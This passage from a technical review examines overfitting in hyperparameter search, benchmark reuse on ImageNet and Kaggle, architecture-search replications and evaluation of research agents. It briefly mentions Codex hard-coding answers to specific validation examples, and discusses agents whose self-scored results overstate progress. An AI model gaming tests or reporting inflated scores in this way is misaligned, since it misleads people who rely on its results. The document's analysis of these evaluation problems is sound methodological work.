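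Two later studies of automated tools reached different conclusions. In *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, Fabris and Freitas (2019) examined a program that chooses both the learning algorithm and its settings. According to Schneider and colleagues, Fabris and Freitas ran the program on 17 datasets and often found a gap between validation and test scores, especially with 1,000 examples or fewer. The number of search steps did not correlate significantly with the size of the gap.

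Schröder and colleagues (2025), whose work Schneider and colleagues also summarise, used 64 datasets to separate two sources of the gap. The first is picking the best of many noisy scores, and larger validation sets reduced it. The second is the optimiser adapting to the validation data as it searches, which could persist on larger sets. This second source grew with the number of steps in Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results to decide what to try next.

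The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because selection bias grows very slowly with the number of candidates, and a study of 17 datasets could easily miss a trend that weak. Schröder and colleagues had more data and isolated the part of the gap that should respond most to a longer search.

Both studies measured the validation gap, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model. For overtuning, the reshuffling data suggest a moderate effect that levels off. The fitted odds of overtuning rise until about three quarters of the way through the 500 configurations and end at roughly twice their starting value. The size of the loss, when there is one, grows by only about 20%.

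Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to guide the search, shows the same split between the two measures. Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 configurations scored by ROC AUC. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but the typical loss was about a quarter smaller with either. HEBO also ended with slightly lower test regret. Schröder and colleagues likewise found a wider validation gap with Bayesian optimisation but slightly better test performance, so on balance the method helped in these experiments.

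### Remedies and their costs

More data helps most reliably, but it is often unavailable. Cross-validation also helps, but it requires training each configuration several times. Some programs avoid part of that training by dropping a weak configuration after the first few splits.

Another remedy, reshuffling, is to draw a new random split for every configuration. With a fixed split, all configurations face the same validation examples, and a region of the search space can look good because it happens to suit those examples. Drawing new splits keeps the same examples from favoring that region throughout the search. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning on average, but it helped in the setting where earlier work had found the largest benefit, a single split scored by ROC AUC. There it cut both the odds and the size of overtuning by about a quarter and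 lowered test regret by 0.006.

In the same setting, reshuffling the split for each configuration made the winner's validation score *less* trustworthy, widening the gap between validation and test scores by 0.055. On a fixed split, chance affects the scores of similar models in similar ways. Reshuffling makes these effects vary more between configurations, so the best of 500 scores is more inflated even though the configuration that earned it is better. Anyone who reshuffles therefore needs separate data to calculate the score they publish.

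One early-stopping rule ends Bayesian optimisation when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the incumbent's validation score. The rule reduced overtuning, but it worsened final test performance nearly as often as it improved it, because some searches stopped before they had found a good configuration. A search can have little overtuning and still perform badly. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search that tries only one configuration has no overtuning but ends with a test error of 0.35, while one that tries ten overtunes by 0.02 and ends at 0.22.

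Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machine classifiers on 118 datasets and found that choosing the winning configuration on a separate selection set made the final models worse, because setting that data aside left less for the search. Choosing the configuration that the optimiser's statistical model rated best, instead of the one with the best raw score, worked better.

None of these methods gives an unbiased estimate of how good the final model is. Nested cross-validation is the standard way to get one without a separate test set:

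1. Divide the data into, say, five outer parts, and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to score each configuration.
3. Train the winning configuration on those four parts and test it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other outer parts and average the five results.

Each search chooses a configuration without using the outer test data on which that configuration is then scored. But with five inner parts and 500 configurations, this takes 12,500 training runs instead of 2,500. The five searches may also pick five different configurations, so the result measures the search procedure more than any one model.

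Nested cross-validation only works if the inner search includes every choice that depended on the data. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often leave out preprocessing choices. They try several ways of filling in missing values or transforming a variable, keep whichever scores best, and then treat it as fixed. This is tuning by hand, and if nobody records it, the evaluation can't account for it. Research agents make such choices constantly. An agent that rewrites its data cleaning until the score improves, then runs a nested search over learning rates alone, will still report an inflated score.

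### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Hyperparameter searches last hours or days, but researchers around the world had been improving image classifiers against the same public test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of that progress was real. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

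"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 images from the larger collection that the benchmark's creators had drawn on. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, with labels checked by paid online workers. Models from a decade of research all did worse on the new sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

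| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

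The best ImageNet model's top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the field's level five years earlier, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Sampling error accounts for about one point either way on 10,000 images. The adaptivity gap comes from researchers fitting their models to the old test images, and the distribution gap comes from the new images being harder or otherwise different.

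Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop changed over time to tell the last two apart. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if that tuning had mainly fitted those images, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This rules out the worst case, in which progress on the benchmark was an illusion, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a roughly constant loss from adaptivity across all models.

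They also showed how sensitive the scores are to the choice of images. For each photograph they recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
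| At random from those above 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images averaged 0.71, so the matched set ought to have been about as easy as the old one.

Recht and colleagues matched their new ImageNet test set to the original by selection frequency, the share of workers who said an image fit its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why this gave the new set lower true frequencies than the original. Each image's frequency was estimated from only about ten workers, so the measurements were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already removed the unclear photographs from their set, but the new pool still contained many. When a new image and an old one both scored 75%, the new one was therefore more likely to be a less clear image that its workers had overrated by chance.

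In a simple version of their model, the share of the new set that looks like the unfiltered pool is c/(n + c), where n is the number of workers per image and c describes how spread out the true frequencies are. With c = 4, their illustrative value, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. A research loop makes the same error when it selects on a noisy score and then trusts that score.

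Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting to the old test images could explain some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the sets, such as the share of photographs that show more than one labelled object (Anzaku, 2024, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*). A decade of reuse therefore probably inflated ImageNet scores by a few points at most, unless the new images are easier in some other way.

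### Why scores can fall while rankings survive

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of how this can happen. Give each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now make the images harder by raising μ, without changing σ, until the number inside Φ falls by 0.4 for every classifier:

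| Accuracy on the old images (%) | Accuracy on the harder images (%) |
|---|---|
| 97 | 93 |
| 90 | 81 |
| 80 | 67 |
| 60 | 44 |

All four scores fall, but their order stays the same. The gap between the top two grows from 7 points to 12, a factor of 1.7, and the gap between the bottom two grows from 20 points to 23, a factor of 1.1. These happen to match the ratios that Recht and colleagues found, 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

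The model also slightly weakens one of the paper's arguments. Harder images alone would make better classifiers lose less accuracy, so the ratio should be above 1 even without overfitting, and a ratio above 1 does not rule out a little overfitting. A fairer check is whether the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for strong and weak classifiers. On CIFAR-10 it falls by about 0.45 for both the AutoAugment network and cuda-convnet. On ImageNet it falls by 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. That difference corresponds to about 1.5 points of accuracy and is not much larger than sampling error, so if the later classifiers did overfit more, they did so only mildly.

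Model rankings hold on new test images only when the models' scores are far enough apart. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old images, but on the new ones their scores were equal to one decimal place, with NASNet slightly ahead. A research loop acts on similarly small leads at every step.

### Kaggle's private test sets

New test images can differ in difficulty from the originals, so replicating a benchmark can't cleanly isolate the effect of reusing it. Kaggle competitions isolate this effect better. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which produces the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which it uses once to determine the winners. Both parts come from the same source, so a public score higher than the private one suggests overfitting or chance.

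*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It examines most closely the 34 that used accuracy as the metric. In nearly all of them, public and private scores agreed well. The largest had 35,247 submissions and showed no sign of inflation even among the top 10%, but it had almost 250,000 public test examples, which left little random variation in scores to exploit.

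A speech recognition competition is more informative, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. Under the standard guarantee, errors could reach 4.7 points for a fixed list of that many models. But among the top 10% of submissions, private scores were slightly higher than public ones. In another large competition, on predicting insurance purchases, the top submissions' public scores were about one point too high.

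In most of the largest competitions, statistical tests showed that public and private scores disagreed more than chance would explain, and the disagreement was strongest among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, a statistical test can detect an effect too small to matter.

Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps, and each had a problem with its data. One did not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. A third had 90 public examples, and the remaining two had private sets of 100 and 209 examples. The meta-analysis suggests at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but notes that a firm recommendation would need broader evidence.

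It deliberately ignores changes in rank because, when hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a random difference of a fraction of a point can move a team many places without any overfitting. This is consistent with the stable rankings on ImageNet, where the models were spread over more than 40 points of accuracy.

### From people and random search to research agents

Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose candidates, so its candidates are in effect a fixed list. The main overtuning figures therefore describe the milder of the two cases in the theory, and are best read as a rough minimum for agents that compare a similar number of candidates on a similar amount of data. A clever agent is still subject to the luck of selection, although one that proposes better candidates will have larger real gains to offset it.

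The evidence on Bayesian optimisation is closer to automated research, because each choice depends on earlier results, and it is fairly reassuring. But those searches lasted 250 steps and could only change settings from a fixed list. Unlike a learning rate, a program can encode the answer to a particular validation example, as Codex showed when it wrote verse numbers into its code.

The ImageNet and Kaggle results involve far more queries, but these came from many people, each of whom saw only part of the feedback. Ideas spread mainly when others could reuse them, so a trick that worked only on particular test images was unlikely to become popular. Kaggle participants also knew that a private test would decide the prize, so they had reason to distrust their public scores. An agent in an overnight loop may receive thousands of scores from one validation set, use all of them in a single line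 of work, and never face a private test. The human record shows that heavy reuse can be harmless. A team could copy the conditions that probably made it harmless, such as a large test set, general methods and a final check on hidden data.

Language models may also have been trained on the test questions in their benchmarks. The image results can't show how much this inflates scores, because the classifiers weren't trained on the old test images. But they do suggest how to interpret scores on a new test. If the new questions are simply harder, all models' scores should fall along a smooth curve, as the image classifiers' scores did. If some models have memorised the old questions, their scores should fall further than those of other models of similar ability, and the ranking should change. A drop in the average score is weak evidence either way, because even a careful attempt to match the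 difficulty of ImageNet made the new test several points too hard.

The same amount of overfitting distorts measured progress more when the gains are small. One point of inflation would hardly have affected measured progress on ImageNet, where accuracy rose by more than 25 points between AlexNet and PNASNet. But a research loop that keeps twenty improvements of 0.2 points each gains only 4 points, so one point of inflation could account for a quarter of its progress.

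## Replication studies of neural architecture search

On CIFAR-10, a standard test for neural architecture search, the leading methods differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so small errors in measurement can decide which one looks best. The field also depends heavily on proxy metrics, because training every candidate fully costs too much. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated how long one graphics processor needs to score one architecture:

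| Method of scoring | CIFAR-10 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Short training | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weight sharing | 0.8 minutes | 0.2 minutes |

Penn Treebank is a collection of text used to train small language models to predict the next word. Training 10,000 image classifiers for four hours each would take four and a half years on one processor. The search that produced NASNet, an early success, took about 2,000 processor-days.

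### Four kinds of proxy

Short training stops candidates early. In the version that Li and Talwalkar used, every architecture starts with one pass through the training data (an epoch). The best quarter then get four times as much training, and this step repeats up to 300 epochs. This risks dropping architectures that learn slowly but might have turned out best.

Weight sharing trains all the candidates at once:

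1. Build one large network that contains every operation a candidate could use.
2. For each small batch of training data, pick an architecture at random and update only the weights it uses.
3. To score a candidate, switch on its part of the network and test it on held-out data without further training.
4. Retrain the winner from scratch.

Some methods replace the random choice in step 2 with a learned one. Either way, the shared weights are a compromise between thousands of architectures, and a candidate trained on its own might have learned quite different weights.

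A learned predictor is a statistical model that estimates a network's accuracy from its layout. It needs some fully trained architectures to learn from and works best on candidates that resemble them.

The proxies that need the least compute require no training. To compute the gradient norm, for example, a program runs one small batch of data through an untrained network, calculates how strongly the error would respond to a change in each weight, and adds up the sizes of these responses layer by layer. White and colleagues report that computing such a score often takes less than five seconds per architecture.

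### Rank correlation

A search only needs to know which candidates are better, so researchers usually judge a proxy by how well its ranking matches the ranking after full training. Kendall's tau compares every pair of architectures:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's ρ has the same range and is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

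Suppose two proxies rank five architectures:

| Architecture | Accuracy after full training (%) | Rank by proxy P | Rank by proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 97.0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 96.5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 96.0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 95.5 | 5 | 4 |

Each proxy misorders one of the ten pairs, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and ρ is 0.9 for both. But selecting by P gives B, which is half a point worse than the best architecture, while selecting by Q gives the best one. A correlation over all candidates gives mistakes at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as mistakes at the top, even though the search selects from the top.

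Li and Talwalkar ran into a worse case with DARTS, a leading method that uses weight sharing. They ran it four times on CIFAR-10 and retrained the four resulting architectures from scratch:

| Error after 100 epochs (%) | Error after 600 epochs (%) |
|---|---|
| 7.51 | 3.05 |
| 7.63 | 2.92 |
| 7.67 | 2.77 |
| 8.38 | 3.00 |

Anyone who had stopped at 100 epochs and picked the leader would have chosen the architecture that finished last of the four. τ between the columns is −0.33, but four architectures are too few to estimate a correlation, and luck in training probably explains some of the final differences.

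### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar mainly asked whether the specialised methods beat a decent random search. Earlier papers had compared their methods with very weak random searches. The paper that introduced ENAS, another weight-sharing method, compared it with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper used 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. In about the same computing time as DARTS, random search with short training could try over 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10.

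| Method | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun | 55.9 | 2.78 |
| Random search with short training | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |

Lower is better in both columns. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model chooses between at each step. A better random search removed most of DARTS's apparent advantage on text, but DARTS kept a small lead on images.

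The random search results also varied. A second run of random search with weight sharing reached only 56.5 on text, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error. Li and Talwalkar also say they scored their random image architectures on the test set before choosing among them, which may make those results look slightly better than they should.

Li and Talwalkar (2019) checked 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six had released code for both the search and the final evaluation, but none of the six had released random seeds. For ENAS, even the published architecture and code did not give the published perplexity.

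In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even weaker baseline of ten architectures drawn at random, with no search. They ran each search method ten times with different seeds, then gave the winning architectures and the random ones the same full training. On text, the random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.13, against 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for NAO, which searches with a learned predictor. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random average, but by less than half a point.

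In tests by Yu and colleagues, ENAS and NAO showed small but significant gains over random sampling on CIFAR-10. The paper's conclusion that none of the three search methods significantly outperformed random sampling therefore overstates its result.

Their more useful experiment traced the fault to weight sharing. They trained each of 32 small text architectures ten times and compared the true ranking with the ranking from shared weights. The rank correlation (τ) averaged −0.004 over ten runs, so the shared weights gave no information about which architecture was better. For image networks, τ was 0.441 in the smallest search space they tried and 0.195 in the largest.

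The ENAS and NAO search algorithms could find good architectures when given accurate scores. When the researchers replaced the shared-weight scores with results from training each image network separately, the chance that a method's best architecture from ten runs would beat the best of ten random ones rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO.

### Training recipes and narrow search spaces

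New search methods are often introduced together with a new way of training the final network, which can raise accuracy whatever the architecture. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the effect of the search from the effect of the training. For each of eight methods, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight random ones from the same search space, using the same training recipe, on five image datasets. The random architectures did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only PDARTS did better on average than the random architectures on all five datasets.

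The training recipe affected accuracy far more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10, with and without common tricks such as masking part of each image or training for longer. The fullest recipe scored over 3 points higher than the plainest, whereas the largest gain from search on that dataset was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best random architecture reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

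Search could also improve results only slightly, because people had already designed the overall layout so well that the remaining details hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Replacing the available operations with deliberately poor ones lowered the scores by only 0.18 points.

Even full training ranks architectures unreliably in such a narrow range. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, τ between the two rankings was only 0.48. A proxy can't be expected to predict a single training run much better than a second run does, so proxies do poorly in this space partly because the target ranking is itself noisy. Changing the depth of the network, as many methods do between search and final training, gave a τ of 0.54 and moved some architectures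 by 18 places out of 32.

### Tables of precomputed results

One response was to train every architecture in a small search space once and publish the results. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) did this for networks built from a small repeated block. The block has six connections, and each can be any of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. Dong and Yang trained them on three image datasets with a fixed recipe, fixed data splits and several random seeds, and recorded the scores after every epoch.

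A search can now look up a result in a table instead of training a network. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) says these tables let researchers compare methods over many seeds in minutes, without differences in search space, training recipe or hardware affecting the comparison. The replications had found these same problems.

The tables also made it easy to check proxies against the truth. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, compared training-free scores with a simple baseline, the number of weights in the network. On NAS-Bench-201, choosing the architecture with the highest score gave these accuracies:

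| Selection by | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet16-120 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| Number of weights | 71.11 | 41.44 |
| Zen-score | 68.10 | 40.77 |
| Jacobian covariance | 68.89 | 25.07 |
| Synflow | 62.22 | 26.08 |
| Gradient norm | 60.02 | 29.27 |

The bottom four are published proxies with some theoretical motivation, and picking the largest network beat them all. But in a second table, where the networks differ in width, Zen-score did better than the number of weights on one of two datasets.

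Most of the proxies, including the number of weights, also correlated much more weakly with accuracy among the top 5% of architectures. Some of that drop is inevitable because the best architectures have similar accuracies and small errors can reorder them, but these are the architectures a search is used to choose between.

### How a field overfits to a table

NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 architectures, but only 6,466 are distinct. The best of 200 chosen at random ranks about 32nd on average, in the top half of one percent. This leaves very little room for a clever method to show an advantage, and *BANANAS* (2019) reports that several algorithms tied for the best result.

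Researchers can also tune their search algorithms against the same public table until the algorithms do well on it. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) notes that many methods reportedly find the best architecture in NAS-Bench-201 reliably, but none is similarly dominant in larger search spaces.

In *NAS-Bench-Suite*, Mehta, White and colleagues (2022) measured how far conclusions from popular benchmarks carry over to others. They ran five search algorithms on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 5. Local search, which keeps trying small changes to the best architecture so far, had the best average rank on the popular NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, at 1.50. On the other benchmarks it averaged 3.13, slightly behind random search at 3.06. Among five learned predictors, the one from NAO had an average rank of 1.17 on the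 same two benchmarks and 4.08 elsewhere. Tuning an algorithm's settings on one search space often made it significantly worse on others.

From one paper to the next, researchers kept the methods and settings that did well on two small tabular benchmarks. The field could therefore overfit to those benchmarks even if no single search did.

### Where search has helped

The best reply to these criticisms is that they mostly concern narrow search spaces and unreliable proxies. With larger spaces and full retraining, architecture search has produced useful networks. NASNet and PNASNet came from automated searches, and they still outperformed most other classifiers on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs.

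Weight sharing can also work. Li, Hoang and colleagues used it to search for an ImageNet classifier within a fixed computing budget, then trained the network it found from scratch. That network reached 74.39% accuracy, averaged over three runs, compared with 73.63% for the network found by the best training-free proxy and 73.08% for the one chosen by its number of arithmetic operations. The comparison has no random-search baseline, but weight sharing beat the simple baseline of counting operations. Its search took 200 processor-hours, compared with 1.5 for counting operations.

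Mehta and colleagues also found a modest general benefit. Across all 25 combinations, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly modifies good architectures had an average rank of 2.36, compared with 3.47 for random search, although it did worse than random search on three of them.

Someone deciding which search method to run next, or judging whether automated research is getting better, needs to know whether an image classifier's accuracy came from the search algorithm, the search space or the training recipe, even if someone who only needs a good classifier may not care.

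### Search by language models

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines whether research agents search over architectures or only adjust settings. If they only adjust settings, they would offer little that older tools don't. The same checks apply as before (a random-search baseline, repeated runs, and full training of the final candidates), but recent work meets them unevenly.

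*LM-Searcher* (2025) averages five runs, but some of its main results come from NAS-Bench-201, a table of architectures and their accuracies. On CIFAR-100 it reached 72.96%, about half a point below the best architecture in the table, which leaves little room for improvement. The table has been public since 2020, so a language model could have seen it in training. In one experiment, LM-Searcher's results got much worse when the researchers scrambled the scores it received for earlier architectures, which suggests that it did not rely on recall alone.

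*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) has much better controls. The study adapts Karpathy's autoresearch loop to English text, proteins, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. It compares an unrestricted agent with an agent that may change only training settings, with random architectures, and with the unchanged starting script. Wijaya repeated each search three to five times, with about 100 experiments per search.

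On English text, the unrestricted agent lowered validation bits per byte from 1.153 to 1.123, while the settings-only agent reached 1.147, so about 80% of the gain came from architecture. On the drug-like molecules, the settings-only agent did better than the unrestricted one. Without the settings-only agent as a control, the unrestricted agent's improvement on the molecules would have looked like a success for architecture search.

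The random baseline is less fair than it appears because it draws from a fixed list of depths, widths and other options and keeps the default training settings, whereas the agent can change those settings and rewrite the script. The main scores all come from five-minute runs. Wijaya also trained 20 of the molecule architectures for two hours, and the correlation between the short and long results was ρ = 0.54. As Wijaya acknowledges, this is enough to detect large improvements but not to rank similar architectures.

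In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) use a language model to design a network, then turn it into a search space by marking parts as replaceable and writing alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search looks for the best combination, giving each candidate 30% of its planned training. The system then retrains the best eight for the full planned training and chooses among them using validation data, without access to test scores.

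It beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. The largest gain from the second stage was on a task with images projected onto a sphere, where test error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. The second stage made the test result slightly worse on two other tasks.

Jeong and colleagues base their main results on one seed per task, but they repeated six of the tasks with nine more seeds. Nearly all the baseline figures come from earlier papers, whose training recipes differ, while the language model chooses a recipe for each network. Yang and colleagues showed how misleading such comparisons can be, but Jeong and colleagues ran separate controls and attribute most of the gain to the architectures. They also compare evolution with random search inside the new search space, which tests the evolutionary part of the system but not the language model's contribution.

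### AutoResearch-RL

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, make much larger claims on much weaker evidence. Their system adds reinforcement learning to Karpathy's loop, so that edits which improve the score become more likely in future. They report these results from one night:

| Method | Validation bits per byte | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| "Human expert" | 2.847 | 1 |
| Random search | 2.791 | 93 |
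| Language model without reinforcement learning | 2.734 | 88 |
| AutoResearch-RL | 2.681 | 101 |

The paper gives one result per method, with no repeated seeds or error bars. The "human expert" is the starting script that the other methods were meant to improve. Random search varies only settings from a grid, while the agent can rewrite the whole training script. The method in the third row uses GPT-4o and the one in the fourth uses Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference between their results could come from the underlying model. The reported scores come from the same validation set that guided the search, and nobody retrained the winner for longer.

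Whether the gaps exceed chance depends on how noisy the scores are. *AutoScientists* measured a standard deviation of 0.001 between seeds on a similar task, which would make every gap in the table significant. But if the noise were 0.038, as in the Mac mini version of autoresearch, the 0.053 lead over the plain language model could easily be due to chance.

The scores are also hard to explain. AutoScientists started from 0.998 bits per byte on the same type of processor, and Wijaya's much smaller model started from 1.153. Jain and colleagues may have reported loss per token instead. If a token covers about 3.5 bytes, a loss of 2.7 per token would be about 1.1 bits per byte.

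Other details do not fit together:

- The abstract mentions about 300 experiments overnight, but the results list 101.
- The formula for the time saved by stopping bad runs early gives a speed-up of 1.52 with the stated inputs, while the paper reports 1.35.
- The formal definition of the reward has the wrong sign and would penalise improvement, although the algorithm printed later has it right.
- A bonus meant to encourage new ideas is largest for edits that closely resemble old ones.
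- The authors describe fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released, without explaining how they got access.

Jain and colleagues also state that the loop provably converges to the lowest achievable score. Their theorem assumes that every experiment is an independent draw with some minimum chance of beating the best score so far. If the draws all come from one distribution, the result also holds for random search, so it is no reason to prefer the agent. If the agent learns from earlier experiments, the draws are not independent, and the proof shows only that the best score converges, possibly to a value well above the minimum.

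The paper also concludes that the loop is safe to run forever because the best configuration can never get worse. Only the recorded score can never get worse, and overtuning can still leave the loop with a worse configuration.

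## Experiments that score research agents on hidden test data

Jain and colleagues reported the same validation scores that had guided their search, so nobody can tell how much of the gain would hold on new data. Other researchers score the agent's work afterwards on hidden test data. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, agents search for days with no measurable overfitting, while in others, most of the apparent improvements don't carry over to the hidden data.

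### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test of machine-learning engineering. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends, and in those cases the researchers made a new hidden test set, usually from 10% of the public training data. An agent gets the competition's description and data, works for up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and submits a file of predictions. The benchmark grades the file and calculates where it would have placed on Kaggle's private leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal. In a competition with more than 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%.

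Kaggle often lets people see a public score several times a day, but MLE-bench only lets the agent check whether its submission file is valid. So the agent has to set aside its own validation data and write its own scoring code, and it guides its search with the score it computes.

The best of the original systems, OpenAI's o1-preview model inside a search program called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, at least one won a medal 34.1% of the time. The second figure is optimistic for practical use, because someone would have to choose which of the eight to submit without seeing their scores on the hidden test.

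*ScienceFlow* (2026) calls MLE-bench the de facto standard for agents of this kind. The benchmark's main weakness is that many winning solutions are public. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to look them up and disqualify code that closely resembles any of 50 top public notebooks for the competition. Neither measure prevents a language model from reusing a winning approach from its training data.

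### The gap between validation and test

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) splits an agent into a search policy, which decides which earlier solution to build on, and a set of operators, which modify that solution. The best combination of policy and operators raised the medal rate on an easier subset of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%.

They also tried choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. No real agent could do this, but it shows how much a poor final choice lowers performance. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is at least as much as they had risen with the improved agent design.

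Some of the 9 to 13 points comes from luck on the test set rather than overfitting. Even among equally good solutions, choosing by test score would pick one that happened to do well, and some of those picks would score high enough for a medal. The figure is better read as an upper limit on what perfect selection could add.

### AIRA2's scoring protocol

AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta, built partly to close this gap. It keeps a population of solutions and has up to eight language-model workers modify or combine the better ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the workers:

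1. Before the search, they split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search score and 10% for the selection score. Every candidate and every repeat of the experiment uses the same split.
2. A worker trains a model and hands in its solution.
3. A separate container scores the solution on the search data. The worker sees the score but never the labels.
4. When the search ends, the system picks the entry with the best score on the selection data, which played no part in the search.
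5. The benchmark's own test set, which neither the workers nor the search can see, provides the final result.

They tested the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Their main measure is percentile rank, (N − R)/(N − 1) × 100, where R is the agent's place among N leaderboard entries. They also ran a version in which the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
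|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank, with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank, without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Medal rate with the protocol (%) | 38.9 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Medal rate without it (%) | 29.7 | 46.5 | 47.5 |

The text of the AIRA2 paper gives the protocol's benefit as 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The medal rates are consistent with 90 runs with the protocol and 101 without, so the averages may not give every competition the same weight.

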